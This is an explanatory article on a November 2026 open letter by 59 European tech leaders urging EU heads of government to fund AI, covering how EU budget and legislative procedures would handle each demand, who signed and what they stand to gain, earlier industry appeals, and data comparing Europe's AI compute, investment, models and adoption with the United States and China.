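# "Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution": the November 2026 open letter from 59 technology leaders

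## What does the letter ask for, and how does the EU decide such matters?

The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026) is an open letter on artificial intelligence (AI). Fifty-nine entrepreneurs and scientists from across the European Union's (EU) 27 member states released it as The54 on 18 November 2026. They addressed it to the 27 heads of state and government; to António Costa, president of the European Council, where those leaders meet; and to Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Their central claim is that Europe competes in AI with only a fraction of its rivals' capital, compute and scaling capacity. Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, mostly specialised chips in data centres. Scaling capacity is the ability to turn a young company into a large one. IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to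 put AI in the next budget* (2026) identifies the rivals as the United States and China.

The signatories believe that the gap widens every quarter. They write that without quick action, Europe will lose its economic competitiveness and its technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to obtain and run essential technology without depending on foreign suppliers or governments. EU governments are now negotiating the Union's long-term budget for 2028–2034, and the signatories warn that "what is not secured in this budget will not exist before 2035".

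### Five priorities and no price

The signatories first ask for simpler rules. They want the Commission's review of EU digital law to lead to binding simplification that goes beyond the first Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. They also want a "28th regime", an optional set of company rules valid across the EU that a firm could choose instead of one of the 27 national ones. Finally, they want employee stock options to be treated the same way throughout the EU. Start-ups often give staff these rights to buy shares in place of higher pay.

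The signatories also think too many European companies start in the United States or move there when they need larger sums. To help companies grow in Europe, they propose steering the savings in pension funds and insurers towards scale-ups (young companies past the start-up stage), completing the single market for capital, opening up more data, and having governments act as anchor customers, whose large early orders give a young firm dependable income.

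The letter asks for dedicated AI funding in both the European Competitiveness Fund, a proposed fund for industry and technology, and the next research framework programme, the EU's main research fund. This public money should attract a multiple of that amount in private money. Until the new budget starts, the letter asks that existing EU spending on information technology go to European AI providers.

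Fourth, the signatories ask the EU and its member states to jointly fund flagship AI institutes over the long term. These would be independent and run on scientific merit, on the model of the ELLIS Institutes, which grew out of a European network of machine-learning researchers.

Last, the signatories want a strategy. IO+ describes this as a standing agenda for AI competitiveness with published targets for investment, compute, talent and adoption, which national leaders would review every year. *Unijna „Lista 54”. Polska inicjatywa w sprawie AI ma obudzić Europę* (2026), a report in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, adds that the signatories expect the Commission and the European Council to adopt the targets.

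The letter does not name a sum of money. The closest it comes is a wish for funding "at a scale visible from Washington and Beijing". That wording probably made the letter easier for 59 people to sign, but it also makes the request hard to check, because governments could budget almost any amount for AI and say they had met it.

Much of the press treated the letter as a budget story. Euronews' *Europe cannot 'sleep through the AI revolution'* (2026) focused its summary line on the dedicated allocation, and Stanciuc's *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn* (2026) opened with it. But the EU can grant only the investment request and its share of the institutes through the budget talks. The other requests go through different procedures, and some are largely outside the EU's power.

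### Who proposes, who decides

Four institutions matter here, two of them with confusingly similar names.

The Commission has one member from each country and a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws. It also manages much of the EU's spending and can take governments to court when they break EU law. It cannot by itself pass laws on subjects such as AI or companies, but existing laws often let it settle the details.

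The European Council brings together the heads of state and government at least four times a year. It sets political direction, normally by consensus, and has no legislative role under the EU treaties. Its conclusions carry great political weight, but a company cannot rely on them in court.

The Council of the European Union, also called the Council of Ministers, is a separate body in which ministers from the 27 governments vote on laws and budgets. Different ministers attend depending on the subject, such as finance or research. The European Parliament, with 720 directly elected members, is the other half of the legislature.

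Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a law. Parliament and the Council of ministers each amend it, usually negotiate a compromise behind closed doors with the Commission present, and must then both approve the same text. The Council can approve it by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A government that votes against a law may therefore still have to apply it. The AI Act, the 2024 EU law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, passed this way, and any further simplification of it would have to as well. Most of what the signatories want on data, including legal certainty about reusing publicly available material, would also have to go through this procedure, since it depends largely on EU copyright and privacy law.

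The voting rule for the 28th regime is less clear, because it depends on which treaty article lawmakers rely on. If they treat the regime as a way to bring national laws closer together for the single market, a qualified majority is enough. If they treat it as a new legal form alongside the national ones, they may need every government's agreement. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice took the second view of the European Cooperative Society, an EU-wide legal form for cooperatives, because it left national laws unchanged. The Societas Europaea, an EU-wide form for larger companies, also needed unanimity, and governments adopted it only in 2001, some three decades after the Commission first proposed it. A 28th regime that needed unanimity could face similar delays.

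Oddly, the signatories did not address the letter to the European Parliament. National leaders can instruct their ministers in the Council, so a letter to the leaders reaches the Council indirectly. But they cannot instruct members of Parliament, who must approve both the simplification of digital law and the budget.

### How the long-term budget is adopted

The long-term budget, formally the multiannual financial framework, follows a stricter procedure than ordinary legislation. It sets a ceiling on total spending and on broad categories of spending for each of seven years, without listing every project. Each yearly budget must stay below those ceilings.

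The Commission published its budget proposal for 2028–2034 in July 2025. Parliament must first consent by a majority of all its members, at least 361 votes, and the Council of ministers must then adopt the budget unanimously. When Parliament votes, it can accept or refuse the text but cannot amend it. It can still win some concessions by threatening to refuse. In 2020 it withheld its support until governments added about €16 billion to the current budget, part of it for research.

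In practice the European Council sets the main budget figures, although the treaties give the formal decision to the ministers. The European Council's president drafts a compromise, consults national governments and revises the draft until none of them objects. Costa was doing this in the week of the letter, with a draft that combined further cuts and a tax on large digital companies, as Euronews' *Budżet UE* (2026) reported on 21 November. The leaders failed to agree at a special summit on 26–27 November and will return to the matter on 17–18 December.

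Unanimity lets any government block the budget, even for reasons that have little to do with the sums. In November 2020 Hungary and Poland held it up because they objected to a new rule that tied EU money to respect for the rule of law. The leaders could let ministers settle the budget by qualified majority instead, but that switch itself requires unanimity, and they have never made it. New sources of income for the EU are even harder to approve, because all governments must agree to them and each country must then ratify the decision under its own constitution, often through a vote in the national parliament.

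An AI allocation needs more than the ceilings, which only limit how much the EU may spend under each broad heading. Separate laws set up the individual funds and define what the money is for. Parliament and the Council of ministers adopt the laws for the European Competitiveness Fund and the research framework programme by the ordinary procedure, in which no government has a veto and Parliament has an equal say. The leaders often fix totals for the largest programmes as part of their deal, as they did for research in 2020, but a reserved share for AI inside a programme would normally go into that programme's own law.

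The law that created the Digital Europe Programme, a smaller fund in the current budget, set a precedent for such a share by reserving about €2.1 billion for AI. The kind of allocation The54 want is therefore legally routine, and the difficulty is its size. Without an AI share in the programme laws, officials would later decide how much of even a generous total goes to AI, and a share of a much reduced fund could come to very little.

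The claim about 2035 holds for large sums but is too strong for individual projects. The budget ceilings run to the end of 2034, and raising them again takes unanimity. But governments revised the current budget in February 2024, mainly to support Ukraine. The AI gigafactories, the very large data centres that the signatories cite as a recent EU effort, were also added mid-budget. Von der Leyen announced them in February 2025, the fifth year of a seven-year budget. The EU can start something new between budgets when it moves money from elsewhere or when governments pay directly, but it seldom finds large amounts of new money that way.

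Missing the December summit would not stop EU spending either. If there is still no agreement when the current budget expires at the end of 2027, that year's spending ceilings carry over. But most spending programmes need new laws to continue, and a late deal would delay their first grants.

### What stays with national governments

Several of the letter's requests concern matters on which EU institutions can set conditions or offer money but cannot decide.

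Taxation is the clearest example. The EU can harmonise taxes only if all governments agree, and the treaty article that allows majority votes on single-market law excludes tax. Much of the value of stock options to an employee depends on when the tax falls due (on receiving the option, buying the shares or selling them) and at what rate, and national parliaments decide both. Putting stock options into a 28th regime would therefore not by itself change the tax bill. The Commission can recommend a common approach, and some governments may follow it, but the signatories want equal treatment in every member state, which would take 27 national reforms or a unanimous EU law.

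Pensions also remain mainly a national matter. Each government decides how much of its pension system consists of invested savings and how much passes straight from today's workers to today's pensioners. A system that relies on direct transfers has little to invest in scale-ups. The EU does regulate how insurers and workplace pension funds manage risk. Parliament and the Council of ministers could, for instance, lower the capital that an insurer must hold against a stake in a young company, which would make such investments cheaper but not compulsory.

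The EU runs research programmes alongside national ones, but national governments supply roughly nine-tenths of the public money. Piotr Sankowski, a signatory who directs Poland's IDEAS Research Institute, blames part of Europe's weakness on this division. *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026) reports his complaints about national silos and duplicated research networks. LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The EU cannot order governments to merge such projects, but it can encourage joint work by paying for part of it, and the treaties allow it to set up joint research bodies. One of these, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, already buys supercomputers with EU and national money. The signatories want similar joint funding for their institutes, which would still require national governments to agree to contribute.

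Responsibility for public purchasing is divided differently. EU directives prescribe how authorities must run tenders above certain values, and generally forbid them to favour local bidders. Ministries, regions, cities and hospitals decide what to buy and how much to spend. Turning governments into anchor customers for European AI would therefore require changing EU procurement law to permit a preference for European suppliers, and changing the habits of thousands of buyers. International trade agreements limit the legal change, because the EU has promised suppliers from the United States and other countries access to many of its public contracts. The EU institutions' own technology spending is a smaller and easier target. The Commission is itself a buyer there and could begin before 2028, although the same trade commitments apply to it.

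The yearly targets need the simplest procedure. The European Council could adopt them in its conclusions at any meeting and ask the Commission to report on progress, with no new law and no vote in Parliament. Meeting targets for national research spending or the use of AI in public services would still depend on each government.

| Priority in the letter | Who would have to act | How they decide |
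|---|---|---|
| Simpler rules | Commission proposes; Parliament and Council of ministers adopt; national parliaments set the tax on stock options | Qualified majority for digital law; unanimity for any EU tax law and possibly for the 28th regime |
| Growth of European companies | Parliament and Council of ministers for financial, data and procurement rules; national governments for pensions and most purchasing | Qualified majority for most EU rules; national decisions for the rest |
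| AI investment | European Council and Council of ministers for the totals, with Parliament's consent; Parliament and Council of ministers for AI's share of each fund | Unanimity for the totals; qualified majority for the laws behind each fund |
| Flagship institutes | EU institutions for the Union's share; national governments for theirs | EU budget and research procedures; voluntary national contributions |
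| Strategy with yearly targets | European Council, with reports from the Commission | Consensus among the leaders, without legislation |

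## Who organised and signed the letter, and how does it differ from earlier appeals?

The54 presents itself as an informal, non-partisan collective. According to the group's website, as IO+ reports, it began as a grassroots effort and invited each signatory personally, for a record in building European technology companies or in AI research. It has closed the list to new names. Because the organisers chose whom to ask, the number of signatures does not show how many other European founders and researchers agree. Most petitions collect as many signatures as they can, which makes their totals a rough measure of popularity.

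Most of what is known about the group's origin concerns Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw and a member of the IDEAS Research Institute, a state institute for AI. Rzeczpospolita calls him the project's initiator. Kostanic, who interviewed him, places him in an initial core group and reports his insistence that The54 is distributed, with no single leader or spokesperson for now. A Polish newspaper has some reason to play up a Polish professor, but the origins of the better-known signatories also suggest that the idea spread from Poland. Mati Staniszewski of ElevenLabs, Rafał Brzoska of InPost, Jarosław Kutyłowski of DeepL and Octave Klaba of OVHcloud all come from there, though DeepL is a German company and OVHcloud a French one.

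Rzeczpospolita describes Sankowski as a long-standing advocate of keeping technical talent in Europe and of giving scientists more computing power. He is also the only scientist from Poland to have won four grants from the European Research Council, the EU's main funder of basic research. His own career may explain the letter's demand for independent institutes. In 2024 he lost his post as head of IDEAS NCBR, a state-owned AI research centre, after a disputed selection process. Many of the centre's researchers protested, and the government later set up the present institute and put him in charge.

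The group has a press office, which sent the letter to The Next Web, where Stanciuc reported it. But it has no spokesperson, so nobody can say on behalf of all 59 signatories how much money would be enough, or which of the five priorities they would give up to secure another.

### Fifty-four or fifty-nine, October or November

The54 took their name from a plan for 27 entrepreneurs and 27 scientists, presumably one of each for every member state. Those figures are still at the top of their website, although the letter below comes from "a coalition of 59 leaders". Kostanic counts 30 entrepreneurs and 29 scientists, 59 in total, so the organisers seem to have ended up with five more signatories than planned and kept the name. In the Polish press, Money.pl's *Pilny apel do władz UE. Podpis złożył m.in. Brzoska* (2026) also gave 59, while Rzeczpospolita wrote that exactly 27 scientists and 27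 entrepreneurs had signed, probably taking its figures from the group's name or website.

Press reports also agree that the signatories come from all 27 countries, but the letter refers only to leaders "across member states". The difference matters a little politically, since a prime minister may pay more attention to a letter signed by a compatriot.

The website gives the letter's publication date as 15 October 2026, but the first press reports came out on 18 November. Euronews and The Next Web published theirs within about half an hour of each other that afternoon, which suggests that a press office had set a release time. The organisers may have settled the text on the October date, or they may have planned to launch the letter then and been delayed. The letter's effect is best measured from 18 November, because few politicians can have known about it earlier.

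That date was eight days before the special budget summit of 26–27 November. The timing helped the signatories get attention, but national officials prepare their positions on a seven-year budget over many months. A letter released in mid-October would have given officials more time to take up a specific request.

### The signatories and their work

Yann LeCun is probably the best known of the scientists. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks, the trainable programs behind most current AI. He led AI research at Meta for many years and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris start-up trying to build AI with a better grasp of the physical world.

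The economist Philippe Aghion shared the 2025 Nobel prize for a theory of how growth arises when new products and firms displace old ones. In 2024 he co-chaired a French government commission on AI that recommended about €5 billion a year in public spending over five years for France alone. A lack of expertise among the signatories is therefore unlikely to explain why the letter does not propose a sum.

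Three other scientists work in the field that would be funded under the letter's proposals. Bernhard Schölkopf is a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. He also heads the city's ELLIS Institute and helped found the ELLIS network. Sepp Hochreiter, who works in Linz, co-invented long short-term memory, a type of neural network that can retain information over long sequences. Speech recognition and machine translation relied heavily on it until about 2017. Max Welling is a professor in Amsterdam and a former vice-president of the American chipmaker Qualcomm. His start-up, CuspAI, uses AI to search for new materials and is headquartered in Cambridge in the United Kingdom, outside the EU.

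Among the companies, ElevenLabs makes synthetic voices, DeepL sells machine translation, and Lovable, which Anton Osika runs from Stockholm, lets people create software by describing what they want. OVHcloud rents out computing power and storage and is one of the largest European-owned firms in a market that American companies dominate. Brzoska, who founded the parcel-locker company InPost, uses AI more than he sells it, but he has experience with the letter's first priority. In 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, asked him to lead a group of business people proposing cuts to regulation. Kostanic also names Silvio Kutić of the Croatian messaging company Infobip, Hristo Borisov of Payhawk, which makes software for managing company spending, and Vytautas Savickas of Source.

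Few of these companies train large general-purpose language models, the most expensive part of the AI business. The signatories most prominent in the press coverage include nobody from Mistral AI, the French company closest to being a European rival to OpenAI, or from ASML or SAP, two of Europe's most valuable technology firms. But those reports name only a minority of the 59, so they do not show that anyone from these firms declined to sign or that The54 did not ask them.

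### Who could gain from which demand

Many of the signatories would benefit if governments did as they ask. The most direct benefit would come from their request to spend existing EU technology budgets on European AI providers. DeepL, ElevenLabs and Lovable sell AI products that public offices could use, and OVHcloud sells the computing capacity to run them. Such contracts can be large. In October 2025 the Commission opened a tender worth up to €180 million for cloud services that meet its sovereignty criteria.

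How much each company would gain depends on what counts as European, which the signatories do not define in this request. ElevenLabs has European founders and a large European workforce, but its parent company is American. Lovable is Swedish but built its product on language models from American suppliers such as Anthropic, so part of what a ministry paid it would go to the United States. A strict definition would do more for sovereignty but exclude some signatories' firms.

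The pension and insurance money that the letter requests would mainly help young companies that still raise capital privately, such as AMI Labs, Lovable and CuspAI. OVHcloud needs it less because it can already sell shares on the Paris stock exchange. Easier stock options would help any signatory that competes with American firms for engineers. Legal certainty about reusing public data would help those that train their own models, including ElevenLabs and DeepL.

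The scientists have interests too. Sankowski and Schölkopf direct AI institutes, and Schölkopf's belongs to the group that the letter uses as its model. Their institutes could receive some of the money or gain prestige and partners from a larger network, but they could also lose staff to better-funded newcomers. OVHcloud might sell services to publicly supported data centres or have to compete with them.

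The signatories' interests do not make their demands wrong. DeepL would profit from a redirected translation budget whether or not its product was the best value for taxpayers, so Kutyłowski's signature is not evidence of that value either way, though a trial in a public office would be. Founders who have raised money in both Europe and America also know things about European finance that a disinterested observer may not. Their interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, most of all where the signatories would gain and somebody else would pay. If technology budgets were redirected, for example, public offices could end up with European products that are more expensive or less capable than American ones. Published yearly targets, by contrast, would not directly bring any signatory money.

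### What earlier letters asked for

Between June 2023 and spring 2026, European technology leaders made at least five joint public appeals to EU institutions on AI or digital technology, most of them for lighter or clearer rules.

The first appeal came in June 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft. More than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, wrote to the European Parliament, Fortune reported. They objected to Parliament's plan to regulate foundation models (large AI models that can serve many purposes) regardless of how they are used. They proposed that the law set out broad principles and leave the rest to an expert body that could adapt to new developments. They warned that the draft would endanger Europe's "competitiveness and technological sovereignty", both of which the 2026 signatories also fear losing. Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, told Fortune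 that he doubted the letter would change the law. He expected the law to burden mostly start-ups, since the largest American firms can afford plenty of lawyers.

In September 2024, forty-nine executives, technologists and academics, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Daniel Ek of Spotify, signed a letter that the law firm Pinsent Masons summarised as a demand for easier use of European data in AI training. According to heise online's *Open letter*, Meta had largely driven it. Meta had an immediate reason to do so. That June it had paused plans to train AI on personal data after the Irish privacy regulator raised concerns, and then said it would withhold some future models from the EU, according to RTÉ's *Tech companies warn over EU AI regulation*.

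In July 2025, 49 business leaders asked von der Leyen for a two-year pause on upcoming duties under the AI Act. Quinn, in *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act*, lists Staniszewski among them, together with Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI and executives from Airbus, BNP Paribas and Mercedes-Benz. Lovable had joined a similar appeal by start-ups and investors a few days earlier. More than 50 civil society organisations, experts and academics supported ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025), fearing that a delay would weaken the protection of fundamental rights.

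The chief executives of ASML, Airbus, SAP, Siemens, Nokia, Ericsson and Mistral AI returned to the subject in a joint article in spring 2026. The Stack reported that they wanted simpler digital rules, with flexible "guardrails" instead of detailed requirements, and merger rules that let European companies grow faster. IO+'s *Europe's tech leaders issue warning* (2026) put more weight on their complaint about divided markets and slow decisions, which they blamed largely on Europe itself. Two critics quoted by The Stack thought the executives had missed the main problem. David Soldani of the telecoms company Rakuten Mobile pointed to Europe's weakness in computing platforms, and the investor Daniel Keiper-Knorr to its lack of a united capital market. The November letter covers both subjects.

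The EuroStack letter of March 2025 is a closer forerunner. The Stack reported that around 80 organisations, including Airbus and the privacy-software company Proton, asked the Commission for a public fund to invest in digital infrastructure and for rules requiring the public sector to "buy European". The 2026 letter makes similar demands for AI funding and for governments to act as anchor customers. Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK, a non-profit for open-source software, has objected to such ideas, warning that a separate European set of technologies would split projects that depend on cooperation across borders.

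Scientists had also proposed something similar to the flagship institutes before the letter. *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI* (Parisi and Contucci, 2025) called for a European research centre, and its first signatories included LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Communications Today lists LeCun among the signatories of the 2023 letter, and he signed the 2024 letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, as Meta's chief AI scientist. His views on EU regulation may not have changed much since then, but he signed the 2026 letter as chairman of a European start-up that could itself receive European support.

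The54's letter differs from earlier appeals in its combination of signatories, addressees and requests. Scientists make up almost half of its signatories, whereas executives dominated the earlier industry appeals. It is addressed mainly to national leaders, while the 2023 letter went to Parliament and those of March and July 2025 went to the Commission. It asks the EU to spend money as well as relax rules, but its request to relax rules is less precise than that of the July 2025 letter, which asked for a two-year pause.

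A research appeal released five days before The54's letter did name a sum. The Initiative for Science in Europe's *Nobel laureates call on European leaders to safeguard the future* (2026) announced that 72 laureates wanted at least €200 billion for the next research framework programme. The Commission had proposed €175 billion, and in October Ireland, which chairs the Council of ministers, suggested cutting that to about €158 billion. The two appeals support each other only if the total budget grows. If governments fix a lower total and reserve a large share of it for AI, The54 could get what they asked for at the expense of other sciences.

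### Did the earlier letters change policy?

In several cases the EU later moved at least part of the way towards the signatories.

| Date | Signatories | Main demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | More than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens | Broad principles instead of detailed rules for foundation models | The AI Act became law in 2024, with binding duties for such models and stricter ones for the most powerful |
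| September 2024 | 49 executives, technologists and academics, including Zuckerberg and Ek | Quick, uniform decisions that allow AI training on European data | Privacy regulators issued a joint opinion in December 2024; Meta began training on European users' public posts in 2025 |
| March 2025 | Around 80 organisations, including Airbus and Proton | A public infrastructure fund and "buy European" rules | The Commission proposed the European Competitiveness Fund in July 2025 |
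| July 2025 | 49 business leaders, including the heads of Mistral AI and ElevenLabs | A two-year pause on coming AI Act duties | The Commission refused, then proposed delaying some duties in November 2025 |
| Spring 2026 | Chief executives of seven large technology companies | Simpler digital rules and easier mergers | Negotiators agreed changes to the AI Act in May 2026 |

The July 2025 letter looks the most successful, because the Commission reversed its position within five months. But Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had already called for a pause in June, and the technical standards that companies were meant to use to show compliance with the Act were running late. The late standards gave the Commission a reason to postpone the duties even without the letter.

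In other cases the policy was under way before the appeal appeared. The Irish privacy regulator asked its European counterparts in early September 2024 for a joint opinion on AI training, about two weeks before Zuckerberg and the others published their letter. The opinion accepted that companies may, under certain conditions, train AI on personal data without asking each person for consent. In July 2024, eight months before the EuroStack letter, von der Leyen promised a competitiveness fund and a preference for European products in some public purchasing. When the seven chief executives published their article, Parliament and the Council of ministers had already adopted positions on changing the AI Act and were negotiating over the differences.

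The 2023 letter had less visible success. In November of that year France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, as the executives had, but the final law included such rules. It is hard to credit the letter with the softening that did occur, because three of the largest governments were also pushing for it.

Companies publish letters when a decision is near, so some change often follows soon afterwards whether or not the letter persuaded anyone. They also lobby in private. The seven chief executives met von der Leyen in Brussels around the time their article appeared, and if they influenced her, the meeting may have mattered more than the article. Better evidence of a letter's influence would be an official record of a changed position that cites the letter, or a passage of law traceable to it.

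The letter has already drawn one open response. Interia Biznes' *Donald Tusk zapowiada szczyt w Warszawie. "Rewolucja AI nie będzie czekać"* (2026) presents Tusk's plan for an AI summit in Warsaw as an answer to it. The summit is more clearly linked to the letter than a policy change some months later would be, though it commits no money.

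## How far behind the United States and China is Europe in AI?

The letter gives no figures for Europe's position. Its only measure of the competition is the "hundreds of billions of dollars" that American companies are investing in AI infrastructure in 2026. The data support the letter on computing capacity and language models, where Europe is very far behind the United States and some way behind China. In the use of AI by ordinary firms, the gap with the United States is small and varies by survey.

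### Computing capacity

The most quoted figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips and money behind AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Kostanic credits Epoch AI with an estimate of roughly 5% for the EU, up to mid-2026. The *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a project that sketches possible futures for the continent, also uses about 5%, but its figure includes Norway and the United Kingdom.

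The estimate relies on customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the finished silicon to its memory and connections, so most cross a border on the way to a data centre. The researchers follow that trade, add China's domestic production and convert the totals into computing power. Counting chips alone would overstate China's computing power. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but that many are weaker models, partly because of American export controls.

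On these figures, the United States has about 14 times as much AI computing power as the EU, and China has twice as much as the EU. The size of the American economy explains little of the American lead over the EU. The table compares each share of computing power with the share of world output in 2025, at market exchange rates, from International Monetary Fund data.

| | Share of AI computing power | Share of world output | First share divided by second |
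|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | about 26% | 2.8 |
| China | about 10% | about 17% | 0.6 |
| European Union | about 5% | about 18% | 0.3 |

The United States has roughly ten times as much AI computing power as the EU per dollar of output and about 19 times as much per inhabitant. The EU would need to multiply its share of the world's AI computing power by three and a half to match its share of the world economy. China's share of computing power would also fall short of its share of the economy, though by less.

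The Chinese figure is the least certain of the three because smuggled chips are hard to count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.) Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the EU's 5% share would be about 850,000. The computing power smuggled into China may therefore be about three-quarters of the EU's total.

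Customs records show where chips are but not who owns them, so an American company's data centre in Ireland or Germany adds to the European share. According to a separate Epoch AI dataset on ownership, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. European companies and governments probably control less than the 5% located in Europe, unless they own a lot of equipment elsewhere.

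Neither measure shows who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of the leading models rent their computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that a machine's location doesn't show who uses it, since cloud customers can work from anywhere. A start-up in Paris can train a model on machines in Virginia. The 5% is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power European companies can normally get, but a much better guide to what they could still use if a foreign government or supplier cut them off.

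Counts of data centres, which politicians also like to quote, make the gap look smaller. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country according to Stanford HAI, and 45% of the world total according to The Asset. But these counts give a small server hall the same weight as a campus with hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and they include many data centres that are not used for AI.

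### Spending on infrastructure

The signatories' figure of "hundreds of billions of dollars" is correct and conservative. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft from their quarterly accounts. The four spent more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Amazon plans to spend the most, at $220 billion.

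Not all of that money buys AI equipment. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery vehicles. The companies also build some of their data centres outside the United States, including in Europe. But the sum leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and the many smaller firms that rent out AI chips. Epoch AI judged in May that AI capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Chinese companies publish less about their spending plans, which are far smaller. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was reported at the end of 2025 to be planning about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) of capital spending for 2026. Alibaba had promised 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years from 2025. Together, these plans come to roughly $40 billion a year, or between 5% and 6% of what the four American companies expect to spend, though both companies may have raised their plans since.

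No private European company spends on this scale. OVHcloud, whose founder signed the letter, had revenue of about €1.1 billion in its 2025 financial year, an amount Microsoft spends on capital investment in under three days. The EU's main response is InvestAI, a plan from February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion over several years. Most of the money would come from private investors, and €20 billion is for AI gigafactories. Even if all €20 billion arrives, it equals about twelve days of spending by the four American companies.

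European governments have not made up the difference by buying AI either. Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion in European public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion in Britain. American public bodies awarded about $20.4 billion in the same years, though that figure also includes research grants.

### Language models

Europe's best general-purpose language model is probably Large 4, from Mistral AI in Paris. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, a page of results from an independent testing company, gives it 26 points on an index that combines nine tests. That is a big advance on Mistral's Medium 3.5, which scores 5, but still far from the top of the index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November.

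The index gives equal weight to four kinds of work, and Large 4's scores vary widely between them. Raschka, who maintains a public gallery of language models, breaks the result down into 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The low coding score is a commercial problem because writing software is one of the main things companies pay AI suppliers for.

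Mistral does not lead among open-weight models either. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came first among them in another of the testers' rankings. The most capable model that a European hospital or ministry can run on its own premises is therefore Chinese.

Broader counts show a similar gap. The economics columnist Soumaya Keynes writes in *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (The Straits Times, 2026) that only one of the top 64 language models is European. Poleg, an analyst who charts data on technology and the economy, estimates from a database of notable models that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, the most capable of their time. This is consistent with Sankowski's complaint about duplicated national projects, since thirty-five models trained on small budgets are not equivalent to one trained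 on a large budget.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that the index may not apply to every use. The index does not test translation or synthetic speech, the fields in which DeepL and ElevenLabs compete, so a company could be among the world's best at either and not appear in the ranking.

### Use by firms and the public

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. More than half of large firms used it, compared with about one in six small ones, and national shares ranged from 42% in Denmark to about 5% in Romania.

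The US Census Bureau's regular business survey found that about 18% of firms were using AI at the end of 2025, and the share has grown since. The survey includes firms with a single employee, which use AI less, and asks only about the previous two weeks. Both differences lower the American figure, so comparing it with Europe's doesn't show that Europe was ahead.

A survey by the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, avoids the problem by using the same questions for EU and American firms. In 2025 it found that 37% of EU firms and 36% of American firms used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), but American firms more often used it in several parts of the business. That difference may matter more than the similar overall rates, because a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or the whole company has reorganised around the technology.

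China has no equivalent survey of firms, but it does have figures for individuals. An official Chinese body counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 37% of the population. Eurostat's figure for the same year was 33% of people aged 16 to 74. Because the two figures cover different age ranges, a gap this small doesn't show that use is more common in China.

These surveys are the weakest support for the signatories' alarm, because if Europe lags at all in using AI, that gap is much smaller than its gap in computing power.

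### Where Europe is strong

ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on silicon. No chipmaker can produce the most advanced AI processors without them. *Europe's trillion-dollar tech giant hides a much bigger obstacle*, a TechRadar column by a technology investor, describes ASML as effectively a barometer for the global AI industry. The boom is already visible in European statistics. The Straits Times notes that Dutch machinery output in September was 43% higher than a year before.

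Europe is weaker in the rest of the chip industry. Soares (2026), in *The EU's AI Boom Could Undermine its Own Chip Strategy*, puts Europe's share of world chip production below 10% and points out that new European data centres will mostly increase demand for processors that American firms design and Asian firms manufacture. A successful gigafactory programme would therefore increase the EU's spending on imported chips as well as its share of computing power.

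How much power a government gets from a company like ASML is debatable. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records separately where firms have their headquarters and where production takes place. The two can differ considerably. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four through production on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that hosting either a firm's headquarters or its production does not by itself give a government control.

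ASML has its headquarters and final assembly in the Netherlands, and the Dutch government decides on its export licences. But a subsidiary in San Diego makes a critical part of the light source, which gives Washington a say, and the Dutch government kept the most advanced machines out of China under American pressure. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, does not believe in using the company to exert political pressure. He argues, according to Blackman in *ASML's warning for Europe*, that no region controls enough of the supply chain to dictate outcomes by deciding who gets chips. ASML has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells worldwide, but its reliance on the San Diego factory suggests that he is right about Europe.

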